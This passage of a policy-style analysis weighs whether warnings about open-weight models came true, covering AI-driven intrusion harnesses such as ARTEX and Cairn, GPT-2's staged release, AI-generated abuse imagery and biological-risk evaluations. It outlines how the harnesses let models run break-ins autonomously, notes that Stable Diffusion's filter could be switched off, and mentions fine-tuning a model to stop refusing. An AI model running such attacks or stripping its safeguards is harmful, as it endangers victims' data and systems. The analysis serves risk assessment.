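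Japan had the steepest rise. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose at least sevenfold. The 16 days ended before Vapor Panda's campaign began and before the month's most alarming flaws became public, so neither can explain the increase. Nippon.com suggests that AI played a part in many of the breaches. But the comparison leaves out the summer, so it can't show whether the increase started before or after GLM-5.3. A breach at one shared supplier could also account for many of the reports.

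On 13 November the FBI warned that since at least August, various attackers had been using ARTEX, a free program that lets AI models carry out break-ins. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the FBI believes people "with minimal technical expertise" could now run complex operations against many targets at once. Its examples included the theft of personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. A break-in at ConnectWise's cloud backup service gave attackers a way into the systems of more than 2,250 customers.

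The NCSC said on 24 November that incidents involving autonomous hacking tools had increased since September, and that some had disrupted organisations' operations. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the agency said that attackers were taking minutes to find weak passwords and badly protected systems that had sat unnoticed for years, rather than using new memory-corruption flaws or known flaws that victims had failed to repair. In the ratio above, the growth the NCSC saw was in P.

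On 5 December the FBI issued another alert, this one about AI-driven campaigns against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. A day earlier, The New York Times had reported intrusions into an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database of warrants and background checks, and systems at the Agriculture Department. According to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*, officials increasingly suspected hackers affiliated with China who had used ARTEX, but American agencies had not publicly confirmed the Chinese connection, and China denied it.

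Some attacks did reach everyday services, including recent ones on refrigeration systems in French supermarkets. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, cited these to show how exposed such equipment is, not what AI can do. Stopping a supermarket's freezers is disruptive, but far less so than the loss of power or hospital care for a million people that the most drastic version of the April warning would require.

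### The October flaws

Five serious security problems became public between 16 and 23 October. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* follows what attackers did with each.

| Problem | Repair or block | Known attacks by early November |
|---|---|---|
| Two flaws in PHP, the language behind most websites ("PHP2Shell") | 21 October | First attempt on 17 October; attackers took over 24 firewalls |
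| Flaw in Brotli, a program for compressing data | 21 October | CISA listed it as exploited; few details of successful attacks |
| Four flaws in Plex, a home media server | Early August | From 17 October, mostly to install cryptocurrency miners and proxy software |
| Flaw in GitLab, where programmers store code | 21 October | None reported for this flaw; attempts on an earlier one |
| Weak keys at eMudhra, which vouches for websites' identity | 17 October | None confirmed |

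The week's events frightened governments, but much of what happened was the work of defenders. Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* reports that the researcher who found the PHP flaws used GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak, a vetted OpenAI programme. Hacktron also credits almost every recent high-profile exploit to researchers with access to leading closed models, and knows of no comparable complete exploit from an open one. Counting these disclosures as harm from GLM-5.3 would blame an open model for discoveries that defenders made with help from closed ones.

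The PHP flaws are still the best candidate for the harm Anthropic described. One of the decoy systems Amazon runs to record attempted attacks logged an attempt on 17 October, four days before the flaws were public, so somebody already had an exploit for a secret flaw in some of the world's most widely used software. Amazon does not know how the attacker got the details, which may have leaked during the repair. Later, a campaign combined the PHP flaws with one in Linux to take complete control of 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Dream, which found the campaign, saw signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' server but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit.

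GLM-5.3 is unlikely to have written that exploit by itself, since it failed even to adapt a working one in Hacktron's test. But one test on one website is weak evidence, and a skilled attacker could have supplied what the model lacked.

Attackers had not exploited the PHP flaws on a mass scale by early November. Hacktron's explanation is that adapting the exploit to each target takes considerable skill and that stolen data is hard to turn into money. Many apparent attacks were also ineffective. Google found that hundreds of published exploits for the PHP flaws did not work, and Kaspersky warned that some of the exploit information circulating was probably AI-generated and wrong. When the firm ELLIO replayed a recorded attack on the Brotli flaw in its laboratory, the final stage failed in all 50 attempts. CISA had by then listed that flaw as exploited, while Help Net Security's forecast of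 6 November still described it as having no known exploitation. A count of exploited flaws can therefore depend on whether it includes failed attempts.

### ARTEX, Cairn and the models behind them

ARTEX is a harness with no model of its own, and users can connect it to almost any company's model. According to iTnews, it gives the model a command line, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that divides a break-in into tasks for several agents. Its developer withdrew the code on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version kept spreading. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

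Cairn, another free harness, works in a loop. The model reviews what it has confirmed so far, picks one action and carries it out, and Cairn records the result as a new fact. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* reports that one Chinese-speaking operator or small team used Cairn to run 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September. The findings come from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The attackers got in or took data at ten of the organisations, and often typed little more than an internet address and a one-line goal. At an American teachers' union, Cairn logged access to more than a million members' records.

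Google first saw ARTEX in its investigations in late August, during the same weeks that GLM-5.3 became downloadable. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects, however many months of data it includes. Evidence about which model was attached to the harness can help separate them, and investigators recovered some.

| Attackers | Harness | Models found |
|---|---|---|
| Operator followed by Unit 42 | Cairn | GLM-5.2 in 13 operations, DeepSeek V4 Flash in 8, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 4 |
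| Vapor Panda | ARTEX | Mainly DeepSeek, plus a commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify |
| Attackers' ARTEX systems described by the FBI | ARTEX | Mostly DeepSeek's Flash models |
| Unknown operator interested in French websites | exploit_agent | Several leading hosted models and locally run ones |

None of these accounts names GLM-5.3 as the model behind an attack, although the FBI lists the GLM family among the models that work with ARTEX. The FBI said attackers preferred DeepSeek's Flash models for their ability, fairly low cost and lack of visible guardrails. TeamT5 had given almost the same reasons in August.

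The preferred models also lacked the ability that set Mythos Preview apart. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed every task in Anthropic's test of taking full control of a program. GLM-5.2, the model behind about half of the Cairn operations, also failed every task, as Kumari notes. Cairn's operator did not need that ability. Unit 42 found that the attacks relied on password guessing, login bypasses, default credentials and old, publicly known flaws, and concluded that AI had increased the volume and coverage of exploitation but not its complexity.

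Attackers had also been moving toward AI-driven attacks before GLM-5.3, as the doubling of attacks that TeamT5 reported in August shows. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* describes another Unit 42 investigation, into a hacker whose agent used DeepSeek to choose targets, download public exploits and attack without further instructions. All the autonomous attacks failed, while three of the hacker's manual attacks succeeded. Cairn's operator did much better just months later, possibly because of the harness, newer models or easier targets. An AI-built zero-day exploit also predated GLM-5.3. Verdict's *Google’s threat unit confirms first AI-driven large-scale exploit* reports that in May Google disrupted a plan to use it widely against an administration tool. The exploit got past two-factor login but required a valid password.

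If Z.ai had not released GLM-5.3, ARTEX would still have spread that autumn, and most of the attackers whose models are known could have kept using the same models. On this evidence, GLM-5.3 was not the main cause of the rise in recorded attacks, though it may have contributed to those in which nobody identified the model.

exploit_agent is the case that fits this account least well. Google found this system on an exposed server, where it compared popular web applications before and after each repair, worked out the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it, with no person involved. Building exploits on that schedule is much closer to the April warning than guessing passwords. But the operator had connected it to several models, so nothing shows that GLM-5.3 or any other single model made it possible. Accounts of its independence also differ. iTnews quotes Rohit Nambiar, an author of Google's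 report on ARTEX, as saying that Google had no evidence of hacking entirely without people, while Google's November report describes exploit_agent as the first such case.

### Attacks that investigators miss or miscount

Investigators often learn which model an attacker used because the attacker was careless. DeepSeek's role in the failed autonomous attacks was discovered because the hacker's agent had misconfigured a file server and exposed everything. exploit_agent was also on an exposed server. ARTEX leaves its name in files and accounts, and Google's analysts say that such harnesses give up stealth for speed. A disciplined group running GLM-5.3 on its own machines, with its own harness, would leave far fewer clues. The known attacks are therefore a sample biased towards the conclusion that GLM-5.3 played no part. The sample also contains fewer independent cases than it appears to, because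 one operator or small team chose the models for all 25 Cairn operations.

Honeypots, which imitate servers and wait to be attacked, are particularly unsuited to detecting the exploits that GLM-5.3 builds best. A browser exploit attacks people who visit a web page, so a surge in such exploits could leave the honeypot figures almost unchanged. The honeypots in Zero Day Clock's data have recorded attempts on only a quarter of all flaws listed as exploited, with coverage ranging from 45% for flaws in network devices to 2% for flaws in operating systems.

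The number of known attacks also depends on how hard companies look for them. When CrowdStrike published its account of Vapor Panda, it advised other organisations to search their systems for names containing "artex" or "artx". Organisations that follow this advice may discover intrusions they had missed, which would raise the number of known ARTEX attacks even if attackers did nothing new. The count depends just as much on definitions. CrowdStrike told reporters that about 140 of Vapor Panda's targets were compromised, but it made some of those judgments with moderate confidence, and its report confirmed activity after the break-in at only nine. Rapid7 examined threat reports of every kind from July to September and found that AI played an operational part in 8% of them. Its vice president Christiaan Beek said that the explosion in AI-driven discovery of flaws was real but that a matching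 explosion in exploitation "hasn't materialized". His figures end in September, before most of the attacks described here became known.

Connecting a group to an attack can take months or years, and identifying which AI model the group used may take longer. VulnCheck found that known groups had used 181 flaws reported in the first half of 2025, and that 147 of these already had evidence of exploitation from before that year.

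### Two readings of the autumn

One reading is that the warnings about AI-driven attacks came true. Anthropic had written that attacks could become much more frequent, and CrowdStrike, the FBI, the NCSC and Japan's regulator all recorded increases within about three months of an open-weight release that nearly matched Mythos Preview. One person or a small team attacked 19 organisations within two weeks, which would previously have taken a much larger staff. A union whose members' records are stolen suffers the same harm whether the attacker used a sophisticated new exploit or a badly designed sign-up page.

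This reading has strong evidence of the harm but weak evidence of its cause. The attackers succeeded with models that lacked the capabilities that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview, so their success is poor evidence of what that model would have done. Their success fits Saxe's June warning about GLM-5.2 much better. TeamT5's August findings had cast doubt on that warning, but the 13 Cairn operations that ran on GLM-5.2 support it.

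The other reading is that the harm specific to a Mythos-level model has not been shown. The NCSC saw old weaknesses rather than new flaws. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said most attackers were "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. No investigator has publicly connected GLM-5.3 to a wave of new exploits.

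This reading is the better supported explanation of the known attacks, but it claims only that GLM-5.3 has not been shown to have caused them. The model could still have played a part. The public zero-day count ends in August at its highest level of the year, an unidentified attacker had a PHP exploit before the flaws were public, and the attackers most likely to use GLM-5.3 well are also the least likely to leave it on an exposed server. Google's monthly counts from September onwards would help most. If zero-days stayed near 20 a month while investigators began to find GLM-5.3 on attackers' machines, the evidence that the model contributed to the rise would be much stronger. If zero-days fell back to nine or ten a month while password attacks kept climbing, cheap agents and free harnesses would look like the cause of the rise.

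## How long to wait for harm to appear

By early December 2026, nobody had traced a wave of new exploits to GLM-5.3, but outsiders had only had its weights for about three months. How much that absence counts against Anthropic's warning depends on the usual lag between a release and the first harm that outsiders can see. It is strong evidence if the lag is a few weeks, but almost no evidence if the lag is three years.

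### Six delays between release and news

Several things have to happen, one after another, before outsiders hear of any harm. The durations in the table are invented and add up to a year.

| Part of the lag | It ends when... | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Someone who wants to do harm gets the model and learns to use it | 1 |
| Building tools | They have software that turns the model's output into something they can use | 3 |
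| Carrying out the act | The attack, fraud or abuse takes place | 1 |
| Detection | A victim or an investigator notices | 2 |
| Attribution | Somebody establishes that a model of this kind was involved | 3 |
| Publication | Outsiders can read about it | 2 |

The time it takes to notice harm and trace it to its cause depends on the kind of harm. People notice a power cut at once, but skilled espionage may go undetected for years. Attribution takes no time if the prediction was only that the total number of attacks would rise, but it can be the longest step if victims have no reason to suspect the true cause. Thalidomide was on sale for about four years before doctors discovered that it caused birth defects.

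Investigators can be slow to publish even when they already have the facts. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and gets them removed. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gave its combined count of AI-generated images and videos for 2025 on 24 March 2026, almost 15 months after 2025 began.

### How far silence should lower belief

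Suppose that a true warning leads to visible harm with probability 0.8 in the end. The remaining 0.2 covers harm that never happens to come to light. A false warning leads to no harm. Suppose also that the lag is exponential with a median of m months, which means that harm still to come is equally likely to surface in any given month, however long people have already waited. The probability that a true warning has produced visible harm by month t is then

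p(t) = 0.8 × (1 − 2^(−t/m)).

Someone who started at even odds and has seen nothing by month t should believe the warning with probability

(1 − p(t)) / (2 − p(t)).

This is the formula used earlier for "could be severe", except that p now grows with time. If the median lag is 12 months, p reaches 0.4 after a year. The probability of seeing no harm by then is 0.6 if the warning is true and 1 if it is false, so a year without harm lowers belief in the warning from 50% to 0.6 / 1.6, or about 38%. The table gives the result for other waits and lags.

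| Median lag | Belief after 1 month of silence | After 3 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 38% | 20% | 17% |
| 12 months | 49% | 47% | 38% | 29% |
| 36 months | 50% | 49% | 46% | 41% |

On any of these assumptions, a month without visible harm is very weak evidence against a warning. A year without it can be strong or weak evidence, depending on the usual lag between a model's release and visible harm, which people arguing about a warning seldom mention.

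Belief in the warning never falls below about 17%, because one true warning in five produces no harm that outsiders can see. If attackers hide well enough to cut the probability of visible harm from 0.8 to 0.4, that floor rises to about 38%. With a median lag of a year, two years without visible harm would then lower belief only to 41%.

The exponential assumption is convenient but wrong in the early weeks, because it makes discovery as likely then as at any later time. Harm that has to pass through six steps rarely appears in the first month. Suppose the lag consists of six exponential steps of equal average length, and the median total is still 12 months. If the warning is true, the chance of visible harm within three months is then less than 0.5%, compared with about 13% under the simple exponential model. Three months without visible harm therefore leave belief in the warning at 50%.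 Two years without it lower that belief to 18%, instead of 29%, because nearly all the harm that would ever surface would have done so by then.

Few people will know in advance how long harm takes to appear. A reader who thinks medians of 3, 12 and 36 months equally likely should believe the warning with probability 36% after a year in which no harm appears. If the warning is true, the chance that the median is 36 months has also risen from a third to a half. A person who defends the warning by asking for more time is therefore reasoning correctly, but the same request will be just as reasonable a year later.

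Watching for the steps that precede harm can shorten the wait. Suppose that, if a warning is true, outsiders have the same 0.8 probability of eventually seeing attackers build tools, but with a median lag of four months. A year without any sign of such tools then lowers belief in the warning to 23%, compared with 38% after a year without visible harm. OpenAI relied on this kind of monitoring in 2019, and its experience shows what such monitoring can miss.

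### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and it could continue a prompt for a page or more in coherent prose. Only about half of its attempts were reasonable, even on subjects common in its training data, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four malicious uses for such models: writing misleading news, impersonating people online, filling social media with abusive or faked posts, and producing spam and phishing messages. The company withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model and published one about 8% of that size.

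OpenAI did not say how much harm it expected or when, though it promised to discuss the decision again in six months. It conceded that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit who would do so first and to give people time to talk about the consequences. It called withholding the model an experiment and said it was not sure this was the right decision.

Academic researchers mostly disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. A day later, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that many saw nothing special in the model and suspected OpenAI of wanting publicity. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* supported the decision, arguing that AI research could not progress sustainably unless researchers considered how people would misuse what they released.

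Over the next nine months OpenAI released the model in stages while other groups caught up.

| 2019 | OpenAI released | Others |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million | Grover, 1.5 billion, announced by academic researchers |
| August | 774 million | OpenGPT-2, 1.5 billion, weights public |
| November | 1.5 billion | |

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) describes Grover, a model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Grover had the same architecture and size as GPT-2 but was trained on news articles, so that it could write a whole story to fit a headline. When it rewrote articles from propaganda websites, readers rated the new versions more trustworthy than the originals (2.42 compared with 2.19, on a scale that went up to 3). Training took two weeks and cost about $25,000, which many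 of the people OpenAI was worried about could have afforded.

Zellers and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from OpenAI. Their model, Grover, detected its own writing with 92% accuracy, against 73% for the best alternative, so they argued that keeping such models private would deprive defenders of their best tool. They shared Grover with other researchers.

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size version. Later that month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language modelling, published one. According to *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues adapted Grover's code, rebuilt the training data from links that Reddit users had recommended, and trained the model on about $50,000 worth of computing that Google provided. On most test sets it predicted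 text about as well as the original. Their stated aim was partly to show that OpenAI's strategy wrongly assumed the model was hard to replicate. Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

The full-size capability was therefore public from late August. OpenAI was watching for misuse, and its main account of what it saw is *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019). They divided potential misusers into people with little skill, people able to build a product such as a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state hackers. To track the first two groups, they monitored forums with a history of organising disinformation and hate campaigns. The people they found discussing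 misuse mostly understood little about machine learning. They attributed this discussion, which had declined by mid-May, to press coverage of the February announcement. They found no one sharing malicious code or documentation for it.

OpenAI released the full model in November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That fairly described its findings but was weak evidence against the February warning, because less than three months had passed since the Brown students published their weights. If the median lag was a year, that period without strong evidence of misuse should have lowered belief in the warning from 50% to about 47%. Solaiman and colleagues also acknowledged that they could barely observe the well-funded groups, which they thought had the most motive and means to misuse the model. Programmers had already connected GPT-2 to Reddit and the chat service Discord, but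 the researchers thought that turning such connections into a working malicious system would be slow.

The following years are more informative. The Decoder wrote in 2026 that the feared harms never happened, probably in part because alternatives were already available. That can explain why OpenAI's own release in November made little difference, but not why people didn't misuse the alternatives. Three years without visible harm, from late 2019 to late 2022, would lower belief in the warning to 23% if the median lag was a year.

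A more likely explanation is that GPT-2 did not save a propagandist much work. In a Cornell University study that Solaiman and colleagues describe, readers found fake articles from the two largest versions credible about 75% of the time, much like real ones from The New York Times. But the researchers had first picked the three or four most readable articles out of every 20. Someone who has to read 20 articles to find three good ones could write a few themselves in the same time.

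The 23% figure still depends on people noticing the harm, and in those years they had no good way to recognise machine-written text. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. Suppose it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one article in 100 was machine-written. Out of 10,000 articles, it would flag 95 written by machines and 495 written by people, so about five in six flagged articles would be human work. OpenAI thought a detector in everyday use would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. If undetected misuse was common, the probability of visible harm was well below 0.8, and the years without visible harm should count for less.

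### Machine-written text after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three years and nine months after the GPT-2 warning, and machine-written text soon became common. By May 2023, NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, had identified 49 sites that appeared to rely almost entirely on AI, and two years later it had identified more than 1,200. Hans Hanley and Zakir Durumeric of Stanford University ran a detector over more than 15 million articles from about 3,000 sites. Between January 2022 and May 2023, the machine-written share rose by just over 50% on mainstream sites and by more than 450% on sites known for misinformation. Researchers from Columbia University and the security company Barracuda estimated that, by April 2025, AI wrote about half of the spam they examined. The share was about 14% for business email compromise, a more targeted fraud in which criminals pose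 as a colleague or supplier.

These figures are better evidence of a change than of its exact size, because a detector's mistakes matter less in year-to-year comparisons if it makes them at a steady rate. The figures also measure the amount of machine-written text, not harm. If a model now writes half the spam that criminals used to write themselves, nobody is worse off unless the criminals send more of it or more people fall for it.

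Even if the harm from machine-written news after 2022 were large, it would not confirm the 2019 warning about GPT-2. ChatGPT follows instructions, writes well at the first attempt and can be used without programming skill, none of which was true of GPT-2. The growth of machine-written news therefore shows what people do with a much better model. It does not refute the warning either, because some earlier misuse of GPT-2 could have gone unnoticed. Evidence about GPT-2 has to come from the years when people who wanted to misuse a text generator had nothing much better.

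OpenAI had also made a broader forecast in 2019, that such technology was making fake content and disinformation cheaper to produce. That forecast has held up much better than the case for withholding GPT-2. Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, drew a similar distinction five years on. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes his essay, in which he wrote that well-founded forecasts of harm do come true at some point, but that people have a "poor record" of predicting when, on what scale and how severely. He thought this was a big problem for anyone using imagined future risks to justify present policy.

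### Image generators

The harm from image generators did appear, and the dates show how long it took. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in April 2022, and at first admitted users slowly from a waiting list. It was concerned about sexual and violent pictures, harassment of real people, and disinformation. It removed much of the explicit material from the training data and tried to stop the model from producing realistic faces of real people. Google announced Imagen in May but released neither the code nor a public demonstration. It cited the risk of misuse and the pornography, slurs and stereotypes in its web training data.

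Stability AI then released a comparable model, Stable Diffusion. The company planned to offer hosted access first and publish the weights later, but according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared. The official download also came out in August. Anyone running the software on their own computer could switch off its filter for sexual images.

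The IWF began monitoring AI-generated abuse imagery in early 2023 and published its first report on it that October, according to IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026). For that first report, its analysts examined one dark web forum where users had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month, and judged nearly 3,000 of them illegal. This was the first solid count, and it came 14 months after Stable Diffusion's release. Offenders had adopted the technology earlier, but nobody can say exactly when, because the IWF was not looking for such images in 2022. Someone who reviewed the warnings in February 2023, six months after the release, would have found no published count and might have called the warnings a false alarm.

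Abuse of the technology has grown since then, though how fast depends on what one counts.

| IWF measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated images and videos | About 7,000 | 8,029 | Up 14% |
| Videos only | 13 | 3,443 | More than 260 times as many |
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 | Up 154% |

The figures for reports come from IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), and the 2024 total follows from the 14% increase. Subtracting the videos from both years' totals shows that still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to fewer than 4,600, even though the total rose. Someone who had chosen to count only still images would have concluded at the end of 2025 that the problem was shrinking, and would have missed the sharp rise in videos.

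The number of still images then rose again. IWF (2026) announced in October that it had found more of them in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives the numbers as 6,310 and 4,512, so the monthly rate was about 2.8 times that of 2025. These figures leave out videos (Mediafax, *Mii de imagini generate de AI cu abuzuri asupra copiilor*, 2026). All of the charity's counts also depend on where its analysts look. AI-generated material is still a small part of their work. The 491 reports of it in 2025 were fewer than one in 600 of the reports of child sexual abuse material that the charity dealt with that year, based on the total in CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* (2026).

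It is harder to date the start of harm from sexual fakes of real people. Deepfakes were already a familiar problem when OpenAI mentioned them in its GPT-2 announcement, so Stable Diffusion can only have made them easier to produce. Recent British figures suggest an increase. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) records 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed that sexual images of them had been faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. But these include images altered with ordinary editing software.

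OpenAI's concerns about image generators were thus more accurate than its concerns about GPT-2. It had named explicit pictures and harassment, which became the clearest harms, but it made no prediction about their scale or timing that others could check. Google gave more weight to stereotypes in the reasons it stated publicly.

There is good evidence that open weights contributed to this harm. The IWF attributes the rapid spread of abuse imagery to a cheap form of fine-tuning that works on a home computer and leaves the original model unchanged. Offenders can adapt a model this way only if they have its weights. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 such adapted models on a single dark-web forum. Hosted models can do similar damage if their safeguards are poor. CBS News reports an estimate from the detection company Copyleaks that xAI's chatbot, Grok, was producing roughly one nonconsensual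 sexualised image a minute in December 2025.

The harm that followed Stable Diffusion's release therefore supports fears about image generators without effective safeguards. It is weaker evidence for OpenAI's decision to keep most people waiting for DALL-E 2, which ran on the company's own computers with filters. OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to everyone that September.

### Setting a review date

An early review would have found very little harm from GPT-2 in 2019 or from image generators in 2022. That finding would have been roughly right for GPT-2 but badly wrong for image generators. Nobody could have told the two cases apart after three months, so whoever runs the check should set the waiting period in advance, based on how long the harm is expected to take to appear.

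One way to choose a waiting period is to decide how far the probability that a warning is correct would have to fall to change a decision. Suppose a regulator would lift a restriction once that probability had fallen from one half to one third. Under the simple model above, this would take about 1.4 times the median lag with no harm appearing. The review should therefore come after four months if the median lag is three months, after 17 months if it is a year, and after more than four years if it is three years.

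Past cases are the best guide to the median delay. After Stable Diffusion's release, it took 14 months for a reliable count of abuse imagery to be published. Cyberattacks can come sooner. Attackers who use a newly disclosed flaw often start within a week, but investigators may take far longer to learn which model the attackers used. A check on hacking therefore needs an early date for counting all attacks and a later one for attributing them to a model. The six-month deadlines proposed earlier for the April warning suit the count. Some harms are too rare for any practical review date to help.

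The plan should also specify what to count and who will monitor it from the first day. The British charity's late start and its diverging counts of stills and videos show how much both choices matter. When the date arrives, the reviewer should publish a verdict, even if it is "too early to tell". The reviewer should extend the wait only for a checkable reason, such as evidence that criminals have only just finished building their tools. A longer lag is always possible, so that possibility alone does not justify waiting.

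Once attackers can get a newer, stronger model just as easily as the older one, new harm no longer supports the warning about the older model, even if the review date hasn't arrived. The exception is harm that investigators trace to the older model or to one no better. A continued absence of harm still counts against the warning, because people who don't cause the harm with the better model would probably not have caused it with the worse one.

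GPT-2 reached the first limit almost at once. OpenAI noted in November 2019 that other developers had released larger language models since August, so even a wave of machine-written spam that winter would have been hard to blame on GPT-2 without knowing which model the spammers used. The absence of visible harm remained informative until it ended with ChatGPT. Image generators have passed the same limit. Stable Diffusion made only still pictures in 2022, so the 3,443 abuse videos of 2025 are evidence about newer video generators and should not be used to check the warnings of 2022.

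## When the feared harm is rare, as with biological weapons

If a warning about hacking is right, attacks should rise by the hundreds, and a reviewer can detect the rise by counting attacks for a year or two. A warning about biological weapons may be right even though an attack is unlikely in any given year, so waiting for one is a very poor test, however carefully the reviewer chooses when to check.

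### How little a quiet year proves

Suppose that releasing a model adds a 2% chance each year of a biological attack that would not otherwise have happened, and that outsiders would notice such an attack at once. If the warning is true, a year without an attack has a probability of 98%. If it is baseless, that probability is 100%, leaving aside attacks that have nothing to do with the model. A person who started at even odds should believe the warning after one quiet year with probability

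0.98 / (0.98 + 1) ≈ 49.5%.

If the warning is true and the chance of an attack is 2% a year, the chance of n years without an attack is 0.98^n. Statistical power, the chance that a check would detect the harm if the warning were true, is therefore 2% after one year and 18% after ten. It reaches 95% only after about 148 years.

| Yearly chance of an attack if the warning is true | Belief after 1 quiet year | After 10 quiet years | Years needed for a 95% chance of seeing an attack |
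|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0.1% | 4 |
| 20% | 44% | 10% | 13 |
| 2% | 49.5% | 45% | 148 |
| 0.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | About 1,500 |

A decade without an attack would all but refute a warning of a 50% yearly chance, but would barely weaken a warning of a 2% chance. Years without an attack are therefore better evidence about the size of a risk than about whether it exists. If the warning is true and the yearly chance is equally likely to be 20% or 2%, five years without an attack would raise the probability that it is 2% from 50% to 73%. Any lag between release and attack would make the early years weaker evidence.

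### The rule of three

When an event has not happened in n years, statisticians put the 95% upper bound on its yearly chance at about 3/n. If the yearly chance is p, the probability of n years without the event is (1 − p)^n, and the bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is close to 3/n when p is small.

Ten years without the feared harm give an upper bound of about 30% (26% if calculated exactly), and it takes 150 such years to lower the bound to 2%. The bound is the highest yearly chance of the harm that is still plausible given the record. It is not an estimate of the risk, which may be far lower.

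OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that it had tested for biological risks, in August 2025. Even if there has been no attack in the sixteen months since then, the record is compatible with an underlying rate of about two attacks a year. With no attacks in 1.33 years, the 95% upper bound on the average number per year is 3/1.33, or about 2.3.

Ten open models that have each been available for a year do not provide ten years of experience, because they share the same potential attackers. A biological attack requires somebody who wants to commit one and can get materials and a laboratory. If there is no such person this year, there will be no attack whether one model is available or ten, and if there is one, that person needs only one of the models.

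If ten models each added an independent 2% chance of an attack, the probability of a year without one would be 0.98^10, or 82%, and such a year would lower belief in the warning from 50% to 45%. If the risk from all ten depends on the same few people, the probability stays near 98% and belief falls only to 49.5%. More years of observation would add information, and so would a model that brought in new attackers, for instance because it was much cheaper to run.

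Open models get similar scores on biology tests. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 60.7% and Kimi K3 scored 60% on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous pathogens, and the five best models were within one point of each other. On a related test about viruses, Kimi K3 and its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, both scored 50.5%.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) warns that a series of open releases could gradually reach a dangerous level even if no single release is a clear step up. If each of ten successive models raised the yearly chance of an attack by 0.2 percentage points, each developer could truthfully call its contribution small, although the total increase would be 2 percentage points.

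### The biology warnings of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model. The company's policy requires these protections if a model reaches a threshold of ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if Anthropic can't yet show that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections. It applied them as a precaution and said it might remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

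Anthropic's classifiers were meant to block only extended help with the whole process of making such a weapon, beyond what people could already do without language models. Anthropic did not try to stop users from getting single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin. It acknowledged that the system might sometimes block legitimate requests.

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July about ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rates it "High" for biological and chemical capability, which the company defines as being able to give a novice meaningful help in creating severe biological harm. OpenAI said that it had no "definitive evidence" of this, but it was cautious because earlier models had been close to the threshold and several small improvements could together push a model past it. It gave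 GPT-5 the same rating and explained it in almost the same words. Bengio and colleagues report that multiple companies added safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that their models could give novices this kind of help.

These warnings are even harder to refute than "could be severe", because the companies said only that they could not rule out the danger. They also released the models with the capability blocked, so, as with Claude Fable 5, a lack of attacks may only mean that the protections worked.

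### Open models with similar scores

An open model with the same biological ability and no lasting safeguards would be a better test. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues trained a version of it to stop refusing and to do as well as possible at biology, as a well-funded attacker might. They compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

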